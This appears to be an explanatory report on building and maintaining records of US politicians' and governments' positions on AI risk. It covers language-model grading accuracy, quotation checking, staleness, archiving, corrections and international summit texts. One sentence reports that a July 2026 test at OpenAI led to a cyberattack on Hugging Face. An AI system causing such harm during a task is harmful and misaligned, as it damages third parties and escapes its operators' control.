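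At that hearing, Ossoff mentioned that prominent technologists were warning of existential risks, including weapons of mass destruction. The page shows five claims that Claude extracted from the press release. None covers this passage, which is the one closest to catastrophic risk. The passage would also be hard to classify, because Ossoff was reporting other people's warnings.

OpenPolicy AI's *Marsha Blackburn* counts a page about children's safety on social media as evidence of the senator's views on AI. It also shows a score of 50% for accountability, although the site had no evidence of Blackburn's views on that principle. Blackburn's overall score of 71% matches the average of all five principles. Without the 50%, the average would be 76%. *The Model as One Rater Among Several* (Gara, 2026) warns against a similar practice in scoring political parties. If a question does not apply to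 a party, a midpoint score gives the party a "phantom centrist position", so Gara leaves the entry blank.

The site's confidence figures seem to reflect mainly how much evidence it found. On Ossoff's page they range from 35% to 51% for principles with one piece of evidence, and from 74% to 81% for those with four or five. A reader could easily take 63% confidence to mean a 63% chance that the score is right, but nobody has tested whether it does.

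### Getting the quotation right

Models are most likely to invent sources when they work from memory. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) tested models without web search and found fabricated references in 10.2% to 98.4% of responses, depending on the model. Among the five models first released in 2026, the share was 35.3%. The problem can be much smaller with web search. Roe compared many of Claude's quotations with their sources and found that very few were invented, though at least one contained a minor mistake.

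Models also tidy up people's wording when they quote them. *Automated IEP Generation from Traditional Chinese Parent-Teacher Interviews via Corpus-Grounded Feature Diffusion* (2026) describes a small test on ten interview transcripts. About 95% of the quotations that DeepSeek-V3.2 extracted matched the transcript word for word, but only 47% of GPT-5.4's and 41% of Gemini-3-Flash-Preview's did. Some of the mismatches were only in punctuation, and the instructions did not require exact wording. The paper's method of checking quotations would suit a record of politicians' positions well. A program searches the saved source for the exact words of the quotation, which takes so little computing that every quotation in the record can be checked.

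An exact quotation can still fail to support the claim next to it. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), researchers had models back up medical claims with word-for-word quotations. Depending on the model, the quotations supported 36% to 79% of the claims under a strict standard and 87% to nearly 100% under a lenient one. Trimming a quotation can cause the same problem. If a model dropped the opening words of Ossoff's sentence about technologists, the rest would read as the senator's own warning.

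A second model can look for such problems, but it may approve a quotation without really checking it. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tested models on legal citations. For about two-thirds of the bad citations they approved, the models wrote that the cited page "expressly states" or otherwise directly supports the point. In the hard cases GPT-5 missed where the passage quoted its source, the quoted words were absent from the cited page 92% of the time. An exact text search would have caught those, so it makes sense to run one first and use the second model only to judge meaning.

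Neither check helps much if the quotation is attributed to the wrong person. The Senate list above includes two Republicans named Scott, and a joint press release may quote several members. Mix-ups can also happen after grading. Gara corrected a dataset of Middle Eastern parties because an import error had attached 154 of one model's 961 ratings to the wrong parties, though each rating might have looked sensible on its own.

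Missed statements are the hardest errors to notice, but a blank result is easier to interpret when the search covers a fixed collection. Capitol Releases archives senators' press releases and op-eds every day, and its question tool draws on only one senator's archive at a time. Its *John Thune* archive contains 649 documents since January 2025. If the tool correctly finds nothing about extinction, a reader knows that Thune did not mention it in those documents. However, the archive leaves out interviews and social media, where a politician may be more candid.

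### How closely models match human coders

Language models can grade political texts about as well as people on familiar questions. In *Positioning Political Texts with Large Language Models by Asking and Averaging*, Le Mens and Gallego (2023) gave models one tweet or sentence at a time and asked them to place it on a scale, such as 0 (extremely left) to 100 (extremely right). They then averaged the answers for each politician or document, using 100 tweets for each senator.

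The best models' scores correlated above 0.90 with ratings by experts or crowd workers, or with roll-call votes. (A correlation of 1 means two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly.) For single tweets, the best models were as accurate as the average rating of about four human coders. Rating 900 tweets cost $1.50 with GPT-4, compared with £1,626 for human raters.

Grading has since become even cheaper. *JEV versus LLMs* (Denney and DiGiuseppe, 2026) reran tests from seven published studies, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna cost less than two cents per thousand decisions at the company's discounted batch rate. In one test, it judged whether tweets were relevant to online content moderation, and agreed with trained human coders on 91% of tweets from a 2021 sample and 84% from a 2023 sample. These figures slightly overstate the model's agreement with human coders, because the researchers scored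 only tweets on which both coders had agreed.

Placing politicians on a left-right scale is also easier than grading their positions on AI risk, because political writers have done it for generations. Le Mens and Gallego caution that researchers need to validate the method for each new use. For a record on AI risk, this would mean having people grade a few hundred statements and comparing their grades with the model's.

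A high correlation shows that a model ranks politicians in roughly the right order, but its scores can still be too high or too low. If a model overstated every member's worry by 15 points, the correlation would stay the same, while many Cs would become Bs and be included in a count like Amram's.

Attia and Chudziak (2026) found a similar pattern in *Knowing Which, Not How Much*. They asked seven models, without giving them any documents, how strongly eight Japanese and South Korean parties had emphasized various issues in their manifestos. When asked which of four parties emphasized an issue most, the models were right 58% of the time, compared with 22% for the best fixed guess. They were right only 22% of the time when placing one party on a four-level scale, where always answering "not a stated priority" would have scored 38%. The models tended to overstate the parties' emphasis, calling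 an issue a moderate or core priority 72% of the time, when the true figure was 34%.

These models were working from memory, so the result applies less to a pipeline that supplies quotations. It is still a good reason not to ask a chatbot to grade Congress without first searching for members' statements. Models do better from memory when reputations are well known. Wu (2025), in *Large Language Models Can Be a Viable Substitute for Expert Political Surveys*, had three models compare 123 US federal agencies in pairs and pick the one in each pair that people saw as more liberal. The resulting scores correlated at 0.80 to 0.90 with a survey of federal executives. A new House member may have no reputation on AI, and a model might then infer the member's position from their party.

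Grades also depend on the wording of the rubric. When Gara added written definitions to the scales, 19% of two models' scores moved by at least 3 points on a 21-point scale. One model had placed the Israeli party Likud at +4 for commitment to liberal democracy, apparently because the party takes part in elections. The score fell to −3 once the definition also covered how a party uses power. Repeating an identical question, by contrast, usually changes little. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) reports median agreement (kappa) above 0.95 for repeated answers with randomness set to the minimum.

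Tone may also affect grades. *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?* (2026) found that when models without special training rated the ideology of news articles on elections and campaigns, their ratings were linked to the articles' sentiment. Human coders' ratings showed no clear link. A model grading statements on AI might similarly rate an angry senator as more worried than a calm one with the same view.

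Using several models reduces the influence of any one model's quirks. Gara's nine models agreed closely, with an alpha of 0.86 (alpha is similar to kappa but also works for numerical scales and many raters). Gara warns that they could still share a bias, as human coders can, because their training data is similar. Their disagreements were useful for finding ambiguous questions. When asked whether the Syrian group Hayat Tahrir al-Sham was for or against the regime, five models put it near −10 and four near +8. They agreed on the facts, but some took "the regime" to mean the government the group had overthrown, and others took it to mean the one the group now led. Models could similarly disagree over whether a vote for the House bill on national guidelines and preemption counts as support for regulation.

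A model's confidence in its grades is a poor guide to which ones need checking. When Denney and DiGiuseppe had GPT-6 Luna compare European parties, 74% of its probabilities were below 1% or above 99%, and the model was overconfident. Someone who checked only the grades in which Luna had low confidence would miss many mistakes.

### How much a person needs to check

If a pipeline collects five quotations for each of the 535 members of Congress and 2% of them are faulty, about 54 of the 2,675 quotations will be faulty. If the faults fall at random, the chance that all five of a member's quotations are right is 0.98⁵, or about 90%, so roughly 51 members will have at least one faulty quotation on their page.

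In practice the compiler does not know the error rate, but can limit it by checking a random sample against the original sources. If a share *p* of all quotations is faulty, the chance of finding no faults in a sample of *n* is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

If 2% of quotations were faulty, a random sample of 150 would have just under a 5% chance of containing no faults. So someone who checks 150 random quotations and finds no faults can be 95% confident that the error rate is no higher than about 2%. When a sample of *n* quotations contains no faults, 3/*n* is a good approximation of this upper limit.

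| Quotations checked | Faults found | Upper limit on error rate (95% confidence) | Faults this would allow among 2,675 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 5.8% | 156 |
| 150 | 0 | 2.0% | 53 |
| 150 | 3 | 5.1% | 136 |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% | 27 |

At two minutes per quotation, a volunteer could check 150 in five hours. The sample has to come from the whole record, since checking only senators' statements would not reveal errors in the records of House members. It will contain few of the rarest and most striking statements, such as warnings of extinction. Journalists and campaigners are especially likely to repeat those, so the compiler should check every one of them separately.

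To find statements that the search missed, the compiler has to check a sample of the politicians for whom it found nothing substantial, because a sample of quotations includes only statements it found. In a case like Roe's, where the model found nothing substantial for 151 members, someone could pick 50 of them at random and search for each by hand. If that search found substantial statements for 10 of them, the model probably missed such statements for about 30 of the 151. The true number could be higher, because people miss statements too.

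## Keeping a record accurate and current

A record that is accurate when published can mislead voters a few months later. AI models gain new abilities within months, and the bills change almost as fast. Legislators in 48 states introduced 1,346 AI bills in 2026, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act. By September they were promoting the FRONTIER Act, and by November Trahan was preparing a stronger version. An entry that reads only "supports the Obernolte-Trahan bill" could refer to any of these.

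The politics of AI regulation has shifted in both directions. In 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, urged a receptive Senate subcommittee to regulate AI. In 2025 he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous", and the senators complained about European rules and the patchwork of state laws. Their rhetoric was "starkly different" from 2023, according to R Street Institute's *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* (2025). LaCasse reports that by September 2026 OpenAI was lobbying Congress for mandatory safety requirements. If a senator changed position in the same way, an entry from 2023 would have been wrong in 2025 and roughly right again in 2026.

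### Who changed position in September 2026

In July 2026 a test at OpenAI led to a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. In the second week of September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that the race to build self-improving models could end in human extinction. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that other current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI also went public with their fears. Dario Amodei and other heads of leading AI companies then called for slower development. Until that weekend, Washington had mostly argued about data centers and their electricity use, according to *Thune sees role for Congress on AI* (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026).

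The clearest change came from Mike Rogers, the Republican candidate for the Senate in Michigan:

| Date | What Rogers said | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Undated, online by June 2026 | "lead the charge or fall behind" | A White House framework for national AI rules |
| August 20 | "I think we need to take a pause, probably" | Data centers in Michigan |
| By September 14 | "we must slow down development" | AI itself |

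The first statement comes from Rogers for Senate's *Rogers Applauds White House AI Framework*, the second from the Washington Examiner's *Mike Rogers backs data center moratorium* (2026), and the third from Basu's *Washington's AI paralysis* (2026), which also includes Rogers's explanation that Amodei's warning had convinced him. Rogers may also have had his opponent, Abdul El-Sayed, in mind. El-Sayed had responded to the Anthropic researchers by calling for a pause in AI development, according to the Washington Examiner's *El Sayed cites Anthropic researchers’ existential warning in call for AI pause*. A comparison based on Rogers's first statement would have shown the two candidates far apart on how fast AI should be developed. By mid-September both wanted to slow it down, although El-Sayed had also called for government ownership of the technology.

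John Thune, the Republican leader of the Senate, is easier to misread. On September 14 he said of frontier models, "Guardrails there make sense to me", and nine days later he told Axios that "the threats are real". These remarks made news because President Trump was calling the danger a "hoax". But Kight (2026) points out in *Thune believes Trump is willing to listen on AI guardrails* that Thune had introduced a bill on AI risks with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar in earlier years. He also still complained of "fear mongering". His position had become more prominent but had not clearly changed. Thune already scored 100% on OpenPolicy AI's May list of senators, so his September remarks could not have raised his score.

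Ted Cruz added a position on AI without dropping an old one. Roll Call's *AI rush prompts raft of guardrail proposals* (2025) reports that in October 2025 he wanted to cut regulation and was still interested in a moratorium on state AI rules. Semafor reports that in September 2026 he wrote that he was working with Klobuchar and Thune on a bill about "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats". Someone can support a narrow federal law on those threats and still want to block the states from passing broader ones.

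A single quotation can misrepresent a politician's position. On September 13, House Speaker Mike Johnson warned Congress not to "smother American innovation". The next day he said "we may need to do something", and the day after that he said AI companies "can self-regulate". Someone classifying his statements could put him in a different category each day, though throughout he wanted the companies to take the lead and opposed a moratorium.

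Trump did not publicly change his position. Thune thought Trump was "not really dug in" against guardrails, but that is Thune's impression of a private conversation, and a record should label it that way. Hakeem Jeffries, the leader of the House Democrats, called for slowing AI development. To show that this was a change, a compiler would need an earlier statement from him on the same question. Many other Democrats called for urgent action without agreeing on what to do. CBS News reports that the House Democrats who wanted to delay the recess wrote that "reasonable minds may disagree" about how to regulate AI.

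Even a specific label such as "supports an AI kill switch" can hide a disagreement. Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, proposed a kill switch that companies would control (Everett and Gold, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, 2026). The Democrat Ted Lieu's kill switch bill would also let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns (Roll Call, *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*, 2026). The label would fit both politicians.

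### How soon the records caught up

News outlets reported these statements within a day or two. On September 15 Roll Call described the positions of about a dozen politicians, including several who had not changed theirs. But a news article covers positions only as of its publication, and its writers have no duty to update it when a politician's position changes.

The collections covering Congress were less up to date. NOTUS published its database in June, and OpenPolicy AI's list of senators dates from May. AI Risk Record, which promises weekly updates, launched in November, after the election. Even if they had been current, none of these would have helped a Michigan voter notice Rogers's change, because he was not a member of Congress. Between mid-September and election day, a voter who wanted current positions would have done better to search the news.

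Positions on data centers had begun to shift by August, when Representative Ro Khanna told Axios that he supported a pause on their construction in Pennsylvania, Michigan and Wisconsin. Axios called this "a shift from his previous stance" but did not say what that stance had been, so readers could not tell how far he had moved. The pause he favored covered only those three states, which are closely contested in presidential elections, and not California, where his district is. A record that listed Khanna as supporting a national moratorium would have overstated the change.

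Axios said the Democratic governors Josh Shapiro and JB Pritzker had also made "stark reversals" on data centers. Pritzker had revoked tax breaks for data centers, and Shapiro's administration had attacked "irresponsible" projects, but both governors had been reluctant to back a moratorium. A record that listed politicians only as for or against a moratorium would have shown no change in either governor's position.

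### A simple model of staleness

A compiler can estimate how quickly a record will go out of date. Suppose each politician changes position at random, at an average rate of *r* times a year. The chance that a politician has not changed after *t* years is *e*^(−*rt*), so the share of entries out of date is

1 − *e*^(−*rt*)

The table compares a slow rate of one change every two years with a fast rate of two changes a year. It assumes that the record's maintainers check every entry at each update and correct all that have changed.

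| Changes per politician per year | Time between updates | Out of date just before an update | Average between updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 month | 4% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 1 year | 39% | 21% |
| 2 | 1 month | 15% | 8% |
| 2 | 1 year | 86% | 57% |

At the fast rate, a record of all 535 members of Congress that was updated monthly would have about 82 outdated entries just before each update. Weekly updates would keep the share of outdated entries below 4%, but only if someone rechecked every member every week.

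Nobody knows the true rate for AI, but a compiler can estimate it from a sample. Suppose someone researches 50 entries again after three months and finds that 6 of the politicians, or 12%, have changed position. Then

*r* = −ln(1 − 0.12) / 0.25 ≈ 0.51 changes a year

At that rate, more than 5% of the record would be out of date after about five weeks. A sample of 50 is small, so the real rate could easily be half or double that.

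The formula counts an entry as outdated after any change, even if the politician later changes back. If there are only two possible positions, the share of wrong entries is (1 − *e*^(−2*rt*)) / 2. After a year at the fast rate this is 49%, compared with 86% in the table, so a year-old record at that rate would be little more accurate than a random guess.

The model's weakest assumption is that politicians change their positions independently and at a steady pace. In September, many of them responded to the same events within a few days. Another burst came on November 25, when leading Democrats demanded new restrictions after Axios reported on safety alarms inside AI companies (Mills, 2026, *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter*). A compiler with limited time would probably do better to check the most prominent politicians right after such an event than to check every member on the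 same regular schedule.

### Dates, old positions and a log of changes

Every entry needs the date the politician made the statement and the date someone last checked it. Rogers for Senate's press release, for example, gives no date, so a reader who found it in October 2026 could have taken it for Rogers's latest statement on AI. The date of the last check shows whether anyone has recently confirmed a two-year-old position.

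When a politician changes position, the compiler should add the new entry and keep the old one. Some voters care mostly about a candidate's current position, while others want to know how firmly the candidate holds it. The older entry may also show that a reversal is smaller than it looks. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill, and in 2026 he signed two others. One provides for independent groups to assess the risks of new frontier models, and the other sets up a register of AI auditors. But LaCasse notes that neither contains SB 1047's kill switch requirement. Newsom may have changed his mind about regulation, or he may have liked the new bills better. A record that listed only the veto and the signatures would make it look certain that he had changed his mind.

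A log should also give the reason for each change. A senator's grade might rise from C to B because the senator said something new, or because the record's compilers found an old speech, fixed a mistake, or rewrote the rubric. Only the first reason reflects a change in the senator. Without the reasons, a journalist comparing two versions of the record could report that senators had become more concerned about AI risk when only the rubric had changed.

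A basic log of changes takes little space. The Inter-Parliamentary Union, an organization of national parliaments, keeps a list of parliaments' actions on AI (IPU 2025). The list gives the date of the latest update, the parliaments added or updated that month, and an address for reporting mistakes. Between the April and May 2026 versions, the number of countries rose from 67 to 68, but the May log lists seven parliaments as added or updated. Most of the month's work therefore probably went into existing entries, which readers could not have learned from the total alone.

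Steptoe's tracker of federal bills uses the simpler method of dating each edition. Anyone who saves the editions can compare them, though finding the differences takes some work. Compilers who keep their data in a version control system, which programmers use to track changes to code, get a complete history automatically, but they still have to write down the reasons for each change.

### Saving the sources before they disappear

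A link is useful only as long as the page stays online. The Pew Research Center found in *When Online Content Disappears* (2024) that 38% of the webpages that existed in 2013 were no longer accessible in October 2023, an average loss of about 5% a year. Many pages vanish soon after they appear, and 8% of the pages from 2023 were already gone by that October. Pew also found that 21% of government webpages contained at least one broken link.

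These figures come from large samples of the web, and politicians' pages may last longer or shorter. Campaign sites are a worry because a campaign has little reason to maintain one after the election. A candidate who runs again can also put new text at the same address, so the link still works but no longer supports the entry. El-Sayed's campaign published a page of AI policy on October 13 (Avachat, 2026, *AI Under Control*), so a compiler had only three weeks to save it before the election.

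Social media posts are even less likely to stay available. Pew found that nearly one in five tweets were no longer publicly visible a few months after posting. Rogers made his September statement on X, formerly Twitter. If he deleted the post, a compiler without a copy would have to rely on the few words reporters quoted.

For about a decade, Politwoops, an archive of politicians' deleted tweets, caught many such deletions. The Sunlight Foundation, which promoted open government, started the American version in 2012. Twitter cut off the archive's access to the necessary data in 2015 and restored it at the end of that year. The news organization ProPublica later took over the project and kept it running after the Sunlight Foundation closed in 2020. After Elon Musk bought Twitter, the company disabled the function that Politwoops used to detect deletions, and ProPublica, which had no other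 source for the data, stopped tracking them.

The safest time to save a source is when a coder uses it. A public archive such as the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine gives readers a copy that the compiler cannot alter, which makes it better evidence in a dispute. The compiler should also keep a private copy, because public archives sometimes fail to capture a page properly or remove it at the owner's request. For a video, the copy should include a transcript and the timestamp of the politician's statement.

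### Who may ask for a correction

Politicians should be able to reply to their entries in a record. They may know of a speech that searches missed, and a wrong entry just before an election could lose them votes that a later correction would not win back. But a press office can quickly write a milder statement and get the politician a better grade for it, which may have happened when NOTUS reclassified a dozen Democrats.

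The compiler can accept replies without handing over control of the record by treating different requests differently:

| Request | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Factual error | The quotation belongs to another senator with the same surname | Correct it at once and note the correction |
| Missing evidence | The office sends a speech from last year | Add it under its original date and apply the rubric again |
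| New statement | The office sends a softer statement in reply to the grade | Add it under today's date, beside the older one |
| Disagreement with the grade | The office calls the label an oversimplification | Publish the reply and ask a coder who has not seen it to grade the evidence |

A new statement can reflect a real change of mind, so it should count under the rubric like any other. If the politician's later votes and speeches agree with it, any doubt about their motive will fade.

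Anyone with evidence should be able to ask for a correction, including voters, journalists and rival candidates. Politicians' offices have good reason to report mistakes that hurt them and little reason to report those that help. For example, a record might make 10 politicians look more hostile to AI than they are and another 10 look friendlier, at a time when every office wants to look friendly. If only the offices check their entries, they will get the first 10 corrected and leave the rest. The record will then have half as many errors, but its overall picture of Congress will be more biased, because all the remaining errors make politicians look friendlier to AI than they are.

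Rivals also have a motive to complain, and a campaign might send dozens of complaints in the last week before an election. The compiler can mark an entry as disputed until there is time to check the evidence. Changing a grade because of a complaint alone would be unfair.

### When the record itself stops

A record can go out of date when its makers stop maintaining it, as the Center for AI Policy's scorecard has. The scorecard is dated September 7, 2024, and lists that year's candidates, including Mike Rogers in an earlier race for the Senate. It misspells the name of Tim Walz, the Democratic candidate for vice president, as "Tim Waltz". The organization ran out of money and shut down in 2025, so no staff remain to correct the mistake or direct visitors to a newer record. Visitors can tell the scorecard's age from its date, but someone who searched for Rogers's views on AI in 2026 and overlooked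 the date could have mistaken a rating of his 2024 website for a current one.

Volunteer projects face a similar risk. Roe warned in *What Washington Says About AGI* that politicians "change their opinions on things constantly" and that it was hard to know which statements were current. The study was a single survey, which is something many compilers could complete over a few weekends. Updating a record for years takes a routine, and the work is least rewarding just after an election, when readers lose interest. Cheap language models help with searching, but someone still has to notice when the program breaks or returns nonsense.

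If a project might not last, its makers can prepare for its end by publishing the quotations and rubric in a file that others may reuse, saving all sources in a public archive, and agreeing on who will take over. If they stop updating the record, they should put a notice at the top of the page with the date of the last check. A record clearly labeled as covering one election remains useful to historians, and to voters when the same candidate runs again.

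### Tech Policy Press's tracker

Tech Policy Press uses a format that holds up better over time. Its tracker, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026), collects what lawmakers have said about the technology and AI investigations they plan for 2027. Each entry has a date, the lawmakers' names, a link and a direct quotation. It also lists where they spoke and, if the quotation came through a news outlet, which one. The newest entries come first, and readers can filter them by topic and are invited to report anything missing.

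The tracker records dated quotations and doesn't grade politicians. Its entry for what Senator Warren said on November 23 will remain accurate even if she later stops supporting an investigation, while a summary of her position would need updating. If the editors stopped working, readers would see from the date of the top entry that the tracker had fallen behind. Politicians' offices also have less to complain about, since they can hardly call a full and accurate quotation an oversimplification.

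This format requires more work from readers, who have to draw their own overall conclusions from the quotations. It also favors whatever is in the news. The entries for November 22 and 23 are about the chip company Nvidia, whose board had just reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive, and the officials who oversee chip exports. The tracker omits lawmakers who said nothing, so it cannot show how common a view is in Congress. It includes planned investigations, which are only loosely related to positions on AI risk. A record of those positions could still borrow the design by keeping dated quotations permanently and summarizing them with grades that the compiler recalculates with each new quotation.

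### What January 3, 2027 requires

The new Congress convenes on January 3, 2027, with Democrats in control of both houses. Any record of its members will need a thorough revision, even if nobody changes their position before then.

New members need new entries. Annie Andrews is taking over Darlene Graham's Senate seat in South Carolina, and her entry will have to be based on campaign statements at first. Graham's entry should move to an archive, because politicians who leave office or lose an election often run again, as Rogers did.

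Bills that have not become law expire when that Congress ends. An entry such as "sponsors the FRONTIER Act" then has to become "sponsored the FRONTIER Act in 2026", and the compiler has to check whether the member signs on to the next version. The new text may differ in ways that matter. Kight reports that in September, Democrats wanted Thune and Klobuchar's bill to require testing before release, while Thune's text only made it optional for companies. A senator could support one version and oppose the other without being inconsistent.

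Leaders and committees change too. Jeffries is due to become Speaker, and Thune will no longer decide which bills reach the Senate floor. Before the election, House Democrats began planning a select committee on AI with subpoena power, according to LaCasse. If they create it, its hearings could lead to more statements on AI risk in a few months than Congress made in most earlier years.

Elections will also shift the totals, and these shifts are easy to misreport. If five senators who support binding safety tests replace five who oppose them, support in the Senate rises by five although no senator has changed position. A record should therefore report changes among returning members separately from changes due to the election.

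The official websites of departing members of Congress usually go offline when they leave office, along with their press releases. A compiler who cites one of these pages should save a copy before the new Congress begins on January 3.

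## Recording the positions of governments

Several officials can speak for a government in the same week. Governments also state positions in laws, budgets, national plans, joint declarations, votes at the United Nations, and readouts, which are official summaries of meetings between leaders.

These sources often conflict. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent played down differences with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over limits on selling AI chips to China, though Bessent had aired those differences himself. Thorbecke (2026) writes in *The AI arms race has a new front* that Chinese officials publicly dismiss existential threats from AI as American fearmongering. Yet an official Chinese policy framework released in September 2026 lists loss of control among AI's risks.

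A law is better evidence of a government's position than a minister's interview, because officials have to apply the law whatever the minister thinks. Interviews are more useful for guessing where policy is heading. UN votes would be ideal, since every country votes on the same text, but many resolutions are adopted without a vote. The General Assembly adopted its first resolution devoted to AI this way in March 2024, so no country had to vote for or against it.

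### Four summits and their declarations

Since 2023, governments have held four large summits on AI, each of which ended with a joint text:

| Summit | Who signed | Wording on severe risk |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | Frontier models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm" |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Leaders of 10 countries and the EU; ministers of 27 countries and the EU; China signed neither text | The ministers named specific dangers, such as help with making chemical weapons |
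| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries, including China; the US and the UK declined | No mention of catastrophic harm |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | More than 80 countries, including the US and China | A general call for secure and trustworthy AI, with voluntary measures |

The UK government (2023) called *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) a "world-first agreement" on the risks of frontier AI. Its signatories affirmed that developers of unusually powerful systems have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety. They encouraged developers to be open about how they would monitor dangerous capabilities, but none promised to require this by law.

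The ministers in Seoul went further and agreed to work out shared thresholds, levels of risk that would be unacceptable without safeguards, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 27 nations and EU to set red lines*. The Korea Economic Institute of America notes that their statement addressed AI's possible use in developing chemical weapons. Voters can check whether governments kept the commitment to work out thresholds, and the Paris statement nine months later contained none.

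As the number of signatories grew, the warnings became weaker. A vaguer text is easier to sign, which may explain some of the growth, but the hosts also invited different numbers of countries. The UK deliberately kept the Bletchley summit small, while India wanted broad participation from developing countries. The totals therefore do not show whether more or fewer governments worried about AI in 2026 than in 2023.

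### Why a signature says little

In Paris, the US and the UK both refused to sign the declaration, for nearly opposite reasons. The US government thought there was too much talk of safety, and Vice President Vance opposed heavy regulation in his speech there. The British government complained that the text was not clear enough about global governance and did not sufficiently address harder questions of national security. A record that listed only signatures would not distinguish the two positions.

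China's signatures are just as hard to interpret. It signed at Bletchley Park, is not listed in the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), and signed again in Paris. Its leaders may have objected to a passage in the Seoul text or had diplomatic reasons unrelated to AI, but they probably did not stop worrying about AI for the nine months between Seoul and Paris.

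Governments also change, so an entry should name the government that signed a text and leave open whether its successor agrees until the successor says or does something about it. The UK government (2024) published the Seoul leaders' declaration on a web page now labeled as dating from Rishi Sunak's Conservative government, which lost power six weeks after the declaration. The US signed the Bletchley and Seoul texts under President Biden, and President Trump's administration may not feel bound by them.

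A signature is more informative when it commits a government to a specific act. Australia, for example, promised in Seoul to create a safety institute and later announced one.

### Trump and Xi in Shenzhen

President Trump and President Xi Jinping had met three times in 2026 by the end of November. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* notes that the White House fact sheet on the May summit in Beijing mentioned rare earths, but China's main readout did not. China also did not confirm an American claim that it would buy over $17 billion of US farm products a year. The analyst Gabriel Wildau called such inconsistencies minor in Michigan Public's *The aftermath of Trump-Xi summit* (2026). The two leaders discussed AI guardrails but signed nothing (Stan, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, 2026).

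A record of China's position on AI based on Trump's remarks during Xi's September visit to Washington would have been wrong. On September 24, Trump said of "super intelligence", the administration's preferred name for AI, that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is", and added, "That is China's position also" (Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026)). The same day, Xi urged safeguards to keep AI under human control, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026) reports that officials from the two countries were discussing guardrails while Trump rejected them in public. Two days later, China published a list of outcomes that included a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents (Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight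 deliverables and understandings* (2026)).

The two governments' accounts differed even on the name of the technology. The White House said that both leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but China's list calls it AI.

The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on November 19, and three accounts of what they had said about AI soon appeared:

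| Source | Claim | How to record it |
|---|---|---|
| Xi, in China's official readout | The two countries should ensure that AI "always remains under human control" | China's stated position |
| Trump, speaking to reporters | The leaders agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed | Trump's account of an agreement, with no details |
| Bessent, on CNBC the next day | The leaders agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions | A US minister's account, absent from China's readout |

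Xinhua's readout, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that "the two sides agreed" to draw up an action plan for their relationship, but it attributes the sentence about human control to Xi. A record should therefore not list that sentence as a joint commitment.

Translation can also obscure a government's position. Xinhua's English version uses "safety risks", while the version Thorbecke quotes uses "security risks". The Chinese word *anquan* covers both meanings. An English reader might take "security" to mean hacking and "safety" to mean accidents or loss of control, so a compiler should save the Chinese text and not base a grade on either translation.

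Bessent said in a single sentence that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" and that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". These are different rules, since a drone that chose a minor target by itself would break the first but not necessarily the second. Udinmwen reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither government has explained how the understanding would work. Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) that the agreement did not appear in any written statement released after the talks.

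It may not be entirely new either. In November 2024 the White House announced in writing that Biden and Xi had affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, though this covered fewer decisions.

A careful entry for the US might read: "On November 20, 2026, Treasury Secretary Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions made with AI. China's readout does not mention this." The remark is reasonable evidence of what the American government is willing to say in public, but much weaker evidence about China, which had no part in Bessent's interview. If China confirms the agreement, perhaps when the leaders meet at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, the compiler can add the confirmation under its own date.

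Trump's "joint guardrails" also need care, because at the same talks he warned that regulation could hamper innovation. Euronews interpreted this as a rejection of global rules in *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Trump could hold both views if the guardrails he meant were voluntary or purely military. Until he describes them, a label such as "supports international rules on AI" would be too strong.

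Thorbecke calls the military understanding the "lowest imaginable bar" for cooperation, but also gives a reason to take China's statements seriously: the Communist Party is anxious about control and would gain little from machines that escape it. That motive is plausible, but it doesn't show whether China would accept limits that other countries could check.

### Testing Andy Burnham's promises

On November 30, 2026, UK Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that countries must agree that humans always keep control of AI. His reason, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), is a possible "tipping point" at which AI improves itself without human direction. Burnham wants an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", with four guardrails. People should be able to notice when AI goes wrong and step in. Developers should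 tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. The public should be able to trust that AI serves good purposes.

These are goals, and a voter cannot easily mark "AI does what we want" as kept or broken. But the statement also contains promises that a voter can test:

| Promise | When to check | What would count as keeping it |
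|---|---|---|
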